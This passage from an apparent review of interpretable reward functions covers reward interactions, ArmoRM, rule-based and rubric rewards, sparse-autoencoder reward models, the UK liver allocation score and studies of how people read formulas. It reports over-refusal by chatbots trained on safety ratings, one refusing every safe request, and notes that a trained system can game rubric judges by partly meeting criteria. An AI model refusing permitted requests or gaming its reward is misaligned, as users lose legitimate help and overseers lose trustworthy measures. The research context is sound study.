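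Ratios behave similarly. Suppose a reward divides the number of correct statements in a reply by the number of words. One more correct statement, at the same length, is worth ten times as much in a 20-word reply as in a 200-word one. A reply with one correct statement in five words also beats one with 30 in 200. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference,

$$\log\frac{c}{w} = \log c - \log w,$$

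which has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues discuss the same effect for products. The ratio and its logarithm rank any two replies identically, so an auditor who only wants to know the ranking can read the simpler version. But they aren't interchangeable in training. A system whose replies vary may get a higher average from one policy under the ratio and from another under the logarithm.

When a rule uses thresholds, its main effects can hide the most important part of it. Suppose one reward gives 1 point if a reply is both honest and helpful, and another gives 1 point if it is either. If all four combinations are equally common, honesty and helpfulness each have a main effect of 0.5 in both rewards. The rewards differ in their average, which doesn't affect comparisons between replies, and in the sign of the interaction. A chart of main effects would therefore look the same for a reward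 that requires honesty and for one that gives a point to helpful lies.

### Restricting the form

One response is to allow only formulas whose interactions are easy to inspect. The additive models from the previous section have no interactions, because they add up one curve per feature. Developers can also let a few pairs of features interact and show each pair as a heat map. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar tested both options on physics equations without noise and compared them with a large, unrestricted ensemble of decision trees. The table gives the average $R^2$ for four of the equations.

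| Quantity to predict | One curve per feature | With three pairs added | Unrestricted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points | 0.229 | 0.966 | 0.989 |
| Torque | 0.760 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Force between two charges | 0.676 | 0.950 | 0.993 |
| Power radiated by a moving charge | 0.444 | 0.835 | 0.988 |

Adding three pairs recovers most of the lost accuracy, but less of it for the radiated power, which depends on a product of several quantities. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar chose these equations because they contain strong interactions, so the table doesn't show how often additive models fail. On four small classification datasets, adding pairs improved the accuracy measure a lot on one and changed it by at most 0.01 on the other three.

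Pairwise terms also make a model harder to read. Each one is plotted as a heat map, which is harder to understand than a curve, and no single plot shows the effect of a feature that appears in several pairs. Ten features can form 45 pairs.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's own proposal, Shape Arithmetic Expressions, allows more complicated interactions but restricts how a formula is built. These are the formulas with plotted curves that fitted the heating of ice well. Two rules keep them readable. The first allows any function of one variable to be applied to a readable expression, since a reader can plot that function. The second allows two readable expressions to be added, subtracted, multiplied or divided if they share no variables. Under these rules, each variable appears only once, and a formula with $n$ variables has at most $4n - 2$ nodes.

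The formula for worked examples and diagrams breaks the second rule, because $a$ and $b$ each appear twice. But it can be rearranged as

$$r = 1.5 - 4(a - 0.75)(b - 0.5).$$

A reader can now see that the score is above 1.5 when one feature is above its threshold and the other is below, and under 1.5 when both are on the same side. Interval arithmetic also gives the exact range of scores, 0 to 3, whereas for the original version it gives −4 to 5.

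Some rewards can't be written with each quality appearing only once. One example is $ab + bc + ca$, which adds up the products of each pair of three qualities, because the relative value of any two depends on the third. A search under these rules would have to return an approximation. It would also be slow. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's program took between 15 minutes and two hours on the small datasets, while the additive models with pairs took less than seven seconds. They acknowledge that some curves may be hard to interpret and that many layers of functions can still overload a reader.

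### A reward with pairs of attributes

Some researchers assume that the true reward for a chatbot's replies has a short formula with interactions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, want reward models to respond to attributes that make a reply good, such as factuality, and not to ones that merely accompany good replies, such as length. In their theoretical analysis, the true reward is

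$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \neq j} \theta_{ij} C_i C_j,$$

where each attribute $C_i$ is +1 if the reply has it and −1 if not, and most of the weights are zero. With five attributes, there are five single terms and ten pairs. They prove that, under idealised conditions, examples that change one attribute at a time allow a regression to recover the weights approximately, even when there are many irrelevant attributes.

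How sparse such a formula is depends on how the attributes are numbered. With +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, the reward for worked examples and diagrams becomes $1.5 + 0.5B - AB$, which has a constant and two other terms, while the original has three terms. But a reward of 1 point for having both attributes is the single term $ab$ in the original coding and needs three terms and a constant in the new one. An assumption that the true reward is sparse is therefore partly an assumption about how to number the attributes.

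Interactions also complicate the training examples. Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to improve a reply on one attribute, check the result, and label the improved version as better than the original. That label is right only if improving the attribute helps regardless of the reply's other attributes. This seems a safe assumption for factuality, but in their quadratic formula an attribute's effect can change sign, as the effect of worked examples does.

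The trained reward models are neural networks, and the quadratic appears only in the theory. With one base model, the training method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. This supports the method, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences follow a sparse quadratic.

### The UK's liver score

The UK ranks many of the adults waiting for a liver using the Transplant Benefit Score, an objective with published weights. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The score uses 28 variables, so it isn't compact, but its parts are ordinary regression models. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, lists the models' estimates.

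A main effect can be misleading when read without its interactions. In the model then in use for cancer patients on the liver transplant waiting list, the logarithm of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, has a hazard ratio of 32,639.6. Taken alone, this means that a 2.7-fold rise in bilirubin multiplies the risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant by more than 32,000. But the model also includes the product of log bilirubin and blood sodium, with a ratio of 0.93 per unit of sodium. The ratio of 32,639.6 therefore applies only to a patient with no sodium in their blood, whereas the lowest sodium value among these patients was 118.

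At the median sodium level of 139, the ratio is $32{,}639.6 \times 0.93^{139}$, or about 1.4. But the table gives 0.93 to only two decimal places, and the unrounded figure could give a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9. A reader therefore can't tell from the table whether higher bilirubin raises or lowers the predicted risk for a typical patient. The paper warns against interpreting the hazard ratios of main effects that also appear in interactions.

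A larger interaction doesn't appear in any table. The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, so a cancer diagnosis changes every weight at once. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that, as a result, the waiting-list models predicted longer survival for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues say the problem was not obvious from the coefficients and that finding it required simulating a population of patients. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

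The score disadvantages younger patients for a different reason, which a reader could find without looking at any weights. The calculation counts survival only over the next five years. Suppose that without a transplant, a 65-year-old would live for one year and a 30-year-old for three, and that with a transplant, each could expect to live for 4.5 of the next five years. The older patient's benefit is 3.5 years and the younger patient's is 1.5, even if the younger one would go on to live for decades. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

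NHS Blood and Transplant disputes the claim that younger patients can't get a liver through the score, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 did so over three financial years. Narayanan and colleagues also note that follow-up studies found the scheme saves more lives than the system it replaced.

The case gives some support to readable objectives, because a patient group pointed out the effect of the five-year limit from the definition of the score in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The warning didn't change the design. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups were still asking for more weight on years of life gained after the first five.

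## What the terms in a formula stand for

The variables in the liver score are well defined. Blood sodium, for example, means the same thing to the laboratory that measures it and to the patient group that reads the documentation. But most of the qualities that a chatbot's reward should cover have no standard measure, and naming a term "helpfulness" doesn't determine what it measures.

### Sparsity, transparency and mechanism

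Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, found a similar problem in equation discovery, where a short equation can contain terms that nobody can explain. They reviewed 16 papers and identified three meanings of "interpretable". Sparsity means that the equation is short and uses familiar functions. Transparency means that a reader can see how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Mechanism means that the reader knows what each term means physically. All 16 papers relied on sparsity, eight also on transparency and two on mechanism. Only one combined all three. Few of the papers defined "interpretable", so Rowan and Doostan often inferred its meaning from context, and someone else might classify some papers differently.

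Their first counterexample to sparsity is a thought experiment about a beam fixed at one end. An experimenter pushes the free end with a force $F$, measures how far it moves, $u$, and fits

$$u = \lambda_1F - \lambda_2F^2,$$

where both constants are positive. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends. The formula also implies that, once $F$ exceeds $\lambda_1/2\lambda_2$, pushing harder moves the beam less. The engineer knows this is wrong and stops using the formula before that point. Now let $F$ be hours of study and $u$ a test score relative to the average. The formula is equally short, but neither term has an obvious meaning, and the reader can't tell whether the downturn is an error or a real effect of exhaustion.

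The parabola fitted earlier to ratings of written explanations has the same form. Its downturn is in the data, but the formula does not explain it. Raters may find a third worked example repetitive, or they may dislike long explanations in general. A developer would want a different reward in each case.

Another thought experiment concerns a substance in a moving fluid. A search returns this equation for its concentration $c$ at position $x$ and time $t$:

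$$c_t = -v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx} + k\,c - m\,|c_x|\,c,$$

where $v$, $D$, $k$ and $m$ are constants. The subscripts mark derivatives, so $c_t$ is the rate at which the concentration changes over time. The first three terms on the right describe the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term matches no familiar mechanism. Even if the equation predicts new data well, a reader can't explain what that term is doing there. Deleting it as unphysical is no solution, Rowan and Doostan argue, because a scientist who keeps only familiar terms can't discover anything.

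Rowan and Doostan contrast this equation with a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material. That formula contains the logarithm of a product of powers of exponential expressions, and nobody could sketch its behaviour from reading it. But they consider it interpretable because its role is clear, which is to convert a deformation into stored energy. They say they would consider it interpretable even if it were a full neural network. By contrast, Kepler's laws of planetary motion, published by 1619, were short and accurate, but Kepler didn't know why they held. On this view, they became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity.

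Rowan and Doostan therefore define a learned model as interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a larger model that does. The definition doesn't depend on length. They concede that short equations have an advantage, because a short equation is more likely to be derived later than anything resembling a neural network. But they doubt that this advantage extends to empirical parts such as the energy formula. A reward fitted to people's ratings is more like these empirical parts, since nobody expects to derive it from laws.

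Rowan and Doostan accept an odd consequence of their definition, which is that new fundamental laws are not interpretable, because nothing more basic exists to derive them from. For an auditor, the definition is also too strict, because someone who reads that a score peaks at two worked examples can predict what a system will learn to do without knowing why raters prefer two. It is too lenient as well, because if a clear role were enough, a neural reward model would pass. Its role is to predict which reply people will prefer. Rowan and Doostan didn't design the definition for audits. They say that questions of safety and trust arise when people apply science, not when they look for its laws.

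### What a reward could answer to

The laws of physics don't determine which terms a reward should have, so an auditor needs another standard, such as a written specification. If each term is supposed to correspond to a clause in the specification, a term without one stands out, like the unexplained term in the transport equation. But the specification may be wrong, and it rarely determines how large each weight should be.

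A stated purpose can expose a bad specification. The liver score is meant to measure how much longer a transplant would let someone live, but its five-year limit doesn't follow from that purpose. However, many purposes are too vague to rule out much. "Be helpful", for example, could justify either a bonus or a penalty for long replies.

A causal account of harm is more demanding. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) reports that some annotators, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. A specification might well require a hotline number, and giving one fits the purpose of supporting the user. An auditor has to ask how the reply would help in order to see that the number is useless to someone in another country. Such accounts are easier to give for hotlines and drug doses than for tone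 or humour, and people may disagree about them.

An auditor can use any of these standards to reject a term if they know what the term responds to. This is hard to determine when a neural network computes the term's value.

### ArmoRM: 19 scores with changing weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built the reward model ArmoRM so that people could check why it prefers one reply to another. It calculates a reward in four steps:

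1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the reply and represents them as 4,096 numbers.
2. A linear layer turns these into 19 scores, including honesty, safety and code readability. It learned to do this from eight datasets of ratings.
3. The model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score.
4. A smaller network, the gate, reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

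As a formula, this is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbosity}}),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives to score $i$ for the prompt $x$.

Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety after the correction, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the first reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second wins by 0.81 to 0.62. Changing the weights makes sense, because safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. But the gate that sets the weights has about 6.3 million parameters. A reader can run the gate on any prompt and see the weights, but can't tell from its parameters how it will weigh safety for other prompts.

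The verbosity correction is a suppressor, like the leniency measure in the earlier example. Most of the scores rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to remove that correlation on one reference dataset. The minus sign therefore doesn't mean that raters dislike long replies. Extra length may still raise the reward, because the correlation may be different in the replies of a chatbot trained on it.

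Two of the 19 scores are named "helpfulness". About 200 people in the United States supplied the ratings for one, and the language model GPT-4 supplied them for the other, following different instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the two scores separate, as they did with "correctness" and "truthfulness".

ArmoRM's readable structure didn't reduce its accuracy. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it started from. But an auditor still has to test the network itself, as *reward-lens* does, to find out what raises the honesty score, because that depends on the network's 8 billion parameters.

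Good ratings of separate qualities, such as coherence, are also scarce. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the separate scores and an overall preference score on one shared network. This makes the separate scores better at ranking replies. It may also make their names less accurate, since a reply could get a high coherence score partly because people would like it for other reasons.

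### Rules checked by a language model

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, began with a written policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. They broke it down into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Some features combine several statements. For example, the probability that a refusal is "ideal" comes from multiplying the probabilities of the qualities it should have and of the absence of those it shouldn't. The total reward is

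$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the 18 to 23 features for that type of request and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary neural reward model trained to reward helpfulness.

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four replies of known rank for each prompt. The loss penalises the formula unless each better reply's total score is at least 1 point higher than each worse one's. Suppose the neural model scores a reply with forbidden content at 2.0 and a good refusal at 0.5. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. If the neural model had already scored the refusal a point higher, the rules wouldn't need to add anything. The weights therefore partly make up for the neural model's mistakes, so a large weight on a rule doesn't show that the rule is especially important in the policy.

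The results are good evidence for written rules. In a human evaluation, a chatbot trained with the rules gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time and refused 3.0% of safe requests. One trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe replies but refused 15.3% of safe requests. An earlier version of that chatbot had refused every safe request in the evaluation because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals, a problem the team noticed only after training. Under the rules, refusing a safe request directly lowers the score.

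However, the rules depend on how well the grader applies them. The table shows how often graders of different sizes matched the researchers' labels.

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin toss. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests, even though the written rules were the same. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging essays.

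A grader can score a conversation on a rule that is irrelevant to it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. To handle such cases, it scores each rule by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which is close to zero when both are small.

### Rubrics

Some tasks need different rules for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives every prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judge checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score, so the weights are only instructions that the judge might not follow. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the single-score version with two judges and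 gives more weight to the more confident one.

When a formula adds up points, a reader can find some problems on paper. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 2 for listing side effects, 2 for a clear layout and 1 for a polite tone. A reply that gets only the dose right earns half the points, and so does one that gets everything right except the dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that criteria can also depend on each other. For example, points for explaining how a drug works mean little if the reply recommends the wrong drug.

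Other problems can't be seen by reading the formula. Many systems use the judge's probability that a criterion is met instead of a yes or no. Suppose two criteria both have a weight of 1. For the first, the judge gives 0.95 to replies that meet it and 0.05 to those that don't. For the second, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Every probability is on the correct side of 0.5, but meeting the first criterion adds 0.9 to the weighted sum and meeting the second adds only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that criteria with equal weights can differ in this way even when the judge makes no mistakes.

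Some methods change what the weights mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales the scores within each group of replies to a prompt, so a reply's reward depends partly on the other replies in its group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from exam design to treat the verdicts as evidence of a single underlying quality, instead of adding up points. How much a criterion counts then depends on how well it separates good replies from bad ones, regardless of the importance its author gave it.

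### Features that get their names afterwards

With ArmoRM, rule-based rewards and rubrics, people name the terms first, then train or instruct a network to match the names. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learned the features first and named them afterwards. Their reward model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They trained the autoencoder on activity from the language model's middle layer over 50 million passages of text. They then discarded the later layers and calculated the reward as a weighted sum of the features. They used preference data to train the weights and the layers below the autoencoder, but kept the autoencoder's encoder fixed.

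In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the sum has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply. A reader can see which features contributed to a score and by how much. This version also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than any conventional reward model in the comparison.

At this stage the features are identified only by number. To name them, the researchers ran SARM on a separate preference dataset, collected passages that activated each feature, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. The table shows four of the named features, each with a passage that activated it.

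| Name | Weight | A passage that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A remark that modular code is easier to maintain |
| General advice | +0.00076 | The same remark |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases |

An auditor who read that SARM rewards ethical considerations would not guess that it also rewards a polite closing line. The naming method uses only passages that activate a feature, so it doesn't show whether some passages about ethics fail to activate it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match human concepts.

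The researchers tested one feature, the one most closely associated with safe replies, by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred replies to safety prompts and barely changed for other replies. This shows that the feature is selective, but not that it detects safety, because it could be responding to the usual wording of refusals.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) get their terms from preference data without any ratings of separate qualities. They record how a network's internal representation differs between the preferred and rejected reply in each pair, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate score. They describe each score by the benchmark categories on which it does best. With one base model, the same score ranked first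 for both humour and user-friendliness. They did not examine the scores one by one, and they say the method doesn't control what each one means.

A term can be useful even if it means very little. With the smaller of two base reward models, a single trained score picked the right reply 71% of the time on a test of personal preferences. Reweighting 100 of the new scores for each category raised accuracy to 90%, while reweighting 100 random directions raised it to 85% instead. Random directions helped much less with the larger base model.

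### Whether the scores match their names

The most favourable evidence comes from *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents display. Three psychologists and a language model scored 100 records of agents' behaviour using the same rubrics. The model's scores matched the people's exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, each scored from 0 to 2. In the most common disagreement, the model gave full credit where a person gave half. Small errors in a consistent direction matter more in a reward than in a benchmark, because a system trained on the reward can learn to meet criteria only partly and still get full credit.

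Agreement was lower in *Autorubric* (2026), where two language models judged reports from three AI research systems. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53. For the most important criteria applied to the best system, kappa fell to 0.31. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, which may explain part of the fall. But training is meant to produce better replies, so it would move a system towards the kind of replies these judges agreed on least.

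Judges can also agree with each other and still differ from the people whose ratings they are supposed to reproduce. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges with human ratings of qualities such as the verbosity of chatbot replies and the cohesion of essays by language learners. The judges matched the human ratings most closely where the rubric described something visible in the text. Where the raters relied on unwritten conventions, such as comparing an essay with those of other learners, all the language models erred in the same direction, because the raters and the models were using "cohesion" for different things. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a high reliability figure as proof that a judge is right. It recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes or fails a reply on each checklist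 item.

Terms with different names may not measure different things. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) examined a model that scores customer-service conversations on four aspects. The scores for the agent and the outcome largely followed the overall verdict, while those for the product and the customer's effort remained distinct. Good conversations may go well in several ways at once, or the model may be making its answers consistent. The study could not fully separate these explanations. Correlations between scores also don't show how a model produces them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that pairs of criteria with similar scores did not always rely on similar internal features.

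Asking a judge model to explain its choice is of limited help, because the explanation can be flawed even when the choice is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique before choosing between two replies. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human's, so some may have given valid reasons that the human left out.

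The problem largely disappears when ordinary code can calculate a term. *RUBAS* (2026) trains AI agents to behave safely using a weighted rubric, with criteria such as whether the agent called the correct tool and avoided unsafe arguments. Fixed programs score every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a model judges. An auditor can therefore read exactly what each of the programmed terms measures.

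## What people can do with a formula they can read

An auditor who can read exactly what each term of a reward measures may want to use that knowledge to predict the formula's score, notice when the score is wrong, or decide when to rely on it. People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction from the model. Some people also saw the model's coefficients, and others did not. For half of each group, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for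 the other half it used all eight. Both versions added $350,000 for each bathroom.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, people with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, doing worse than even people who saw no formula.

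The last two apartments tested whether people noticed mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients made people's estimates of its price worse, and people with no model did best.

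The visible formula didn't help people decide when to rely on the model either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

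Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People who are busy reading coefficients may overlook a strange apartment. People may also stay close to the last number they gave, and those who could see the formula had just correctly guessed the model's high prediction. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. Since nobody had guessed the model's prediction, information overload seems to be enough to cause the problem. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference.

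The researchers themselves had found the model's weakness by reading its formula. It would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms if nothing else changed, and they chose the strange apartments for that reason. They say the weakness would have been harder to find in a hidden model. A system trained to maximise this formula would keep adding bathrooms to apartments. The researchers were looking for inputs that would break the model, which is much closer to an auditor's work than the participants' task of pricing one apartment at a time. The experiments don't show how many auditors would have spotted the weakness, because nobody asked the participants to look for it.

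### Working through the calculation

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could calculate a model's output themselves. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The models had two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a form took people through each multiplication and addition.

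Participants first had to work out the model's yes-or-no output. They then had to work out the new output after a slight change to one input, without another form to fill in. Slack and colleagues have in mind a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how small changes would affect it.

| Model | First output correct | Changed output correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
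| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

A guess would be right half the time on each question, so if everyone who couldn't work out the regression's first output guessed, only about 27% of people worked it out. That is a poor result for a formula with at most five inputs, although Slack and colleagues think some participants may not have understood the task.

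People took longer as the number of operations grew, and sometimes spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with more operations for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, possibly because they covered a narrower range of operation counts. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from the type of model. They also cite an earlier set of studies, with 900 people, in which more complicated rules slowed readers down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

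### How long is too long

A common rule of thumb limits readable formulas to about 10 to 20 nodes. Neither set of experiments was designed to test this limit, but the apartment study gives it some support. Written as a tree, the two-feature formula has 9 nodes and the eight-feature one has 33, and only the shorter one helped people predict the model. But the logistic regressions had 9 to 21 nodes, not counting the final conversion to a probability, and people still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

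Researchers who build these formulas often accept much longer ones. *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020) describes a 49-node formula as still acceptable for someone managing roads. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) reports median sizes of 50 and 100 nodes for two leading programs on physics equations. *GESR* (2026) measures the readability of its results by node count and allows up to 80 nodes. None of these figures comes from a test of readers. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) calls interpretation "mostly subjective" and says it depends on how intuitive the functions are, whether the formula splits into understandable parts, and what the features mean.

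Limiting the number of nodes in a formula also limits the number of features it can use. A weighted sum of $k$ features has $4k - 1$ nodes, so a 20-node limit allows at most five. The HelpSteer2 reward, with three ratings, has 11 nodes. A plain weighted sum of ArmoRM's 19 scores would have 75, even without the verbosity correction or the network that sets the weights. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that anyone who judges formulas by size must either give up on problems with many variables or accept that very large formulas can be readable.

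### Asking an expert

A 2022 competition tried replacing the node count with an expert's judgement. In *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) asked an infectious disease specialist to assess formulas for forecasting Covid-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. For each formula, the specialist rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5.

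The later journal article, *SRBench++*, reports only a combined score for accuracy, simplicity and trust. The program uDSR came first with 5.75, and E2ET came last of eight with 2.72. The article describes uDSR's winning formula as a plausible linear model with one interaction. One specialist gave all the trust ratings after seeing each formula's accuracy and simplicity scores and plots of its forecasts, so the ratings are not independent of length. They also don't measure the ability to find errors, because the organisers didn't plant any for the specialist to catch.

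De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert must first decide what "interpretable" means to them, and that comparing every pair of formulas would take too long. They add that a formula with nested functions can be harder to reason about than an unnested formula twice as long.

The 2025 revision of the benchmark compares 25 programs on accuracy, complexity and energy use (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, *Call for Action*, 2025). It has one track for standard regression datasets and one for scientific data, but none for expert judgement.

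### The asthma rule

The best evidence that readable models help people find errors is the pneumonia case that Lipton retells. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, a neural network ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a less accurate model, made of simple rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

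People didn't need medical training to be suspicious of a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, as Caruana points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Explaining the prediction took more knowledge. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, and they knew that hospitals often sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. Caruana's 2017 slides, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The team also knew how hospitals would use the model. If hospitals relied on it to decide whom to admit, they could deny patients with asthma the care that had kept their risk low.

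The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could correct that, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it might contain. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. It showed the same asthma effect, and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team in the 1990s had not recognised either pattern, and both may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The heart rate curve also revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the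 data had entered all normal rates as zero.

This model has 56 terms, most of them plotted curves, so it is far from compact. Readers could find its errors because they could examine one term at a time and compare it with what they knew about medicine. The case is strong evidence for readable models, but much weaker evidence for short ones. The asthma error was also unusually easy to notice because the effect had the wrong sign. Readers would probably have missed a weight with the right sign but half the correct size.

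An expert who finds the error can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data can't show how much asthma should raise it, because most of the patients with asthma had received intensive treatment.

Whether the term is an error depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, slides from 2022, Caruana says that the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. The formula is the same in both cases, so people can't tell when to rely on it just by reading it.

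### Explaining a reward to people

Someone who reads a reward also has to imagine how an agent will pursue it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), by Sanneman and Shah, considers robots that try to infer what a person wants. Sanneman and Shah argue that the person can teach such a robot more efficiently if they can see where its inferred reward is wrong. They also propose several ways to test whether someone has understood a reward function, since a person may read one without knowing what it implies.

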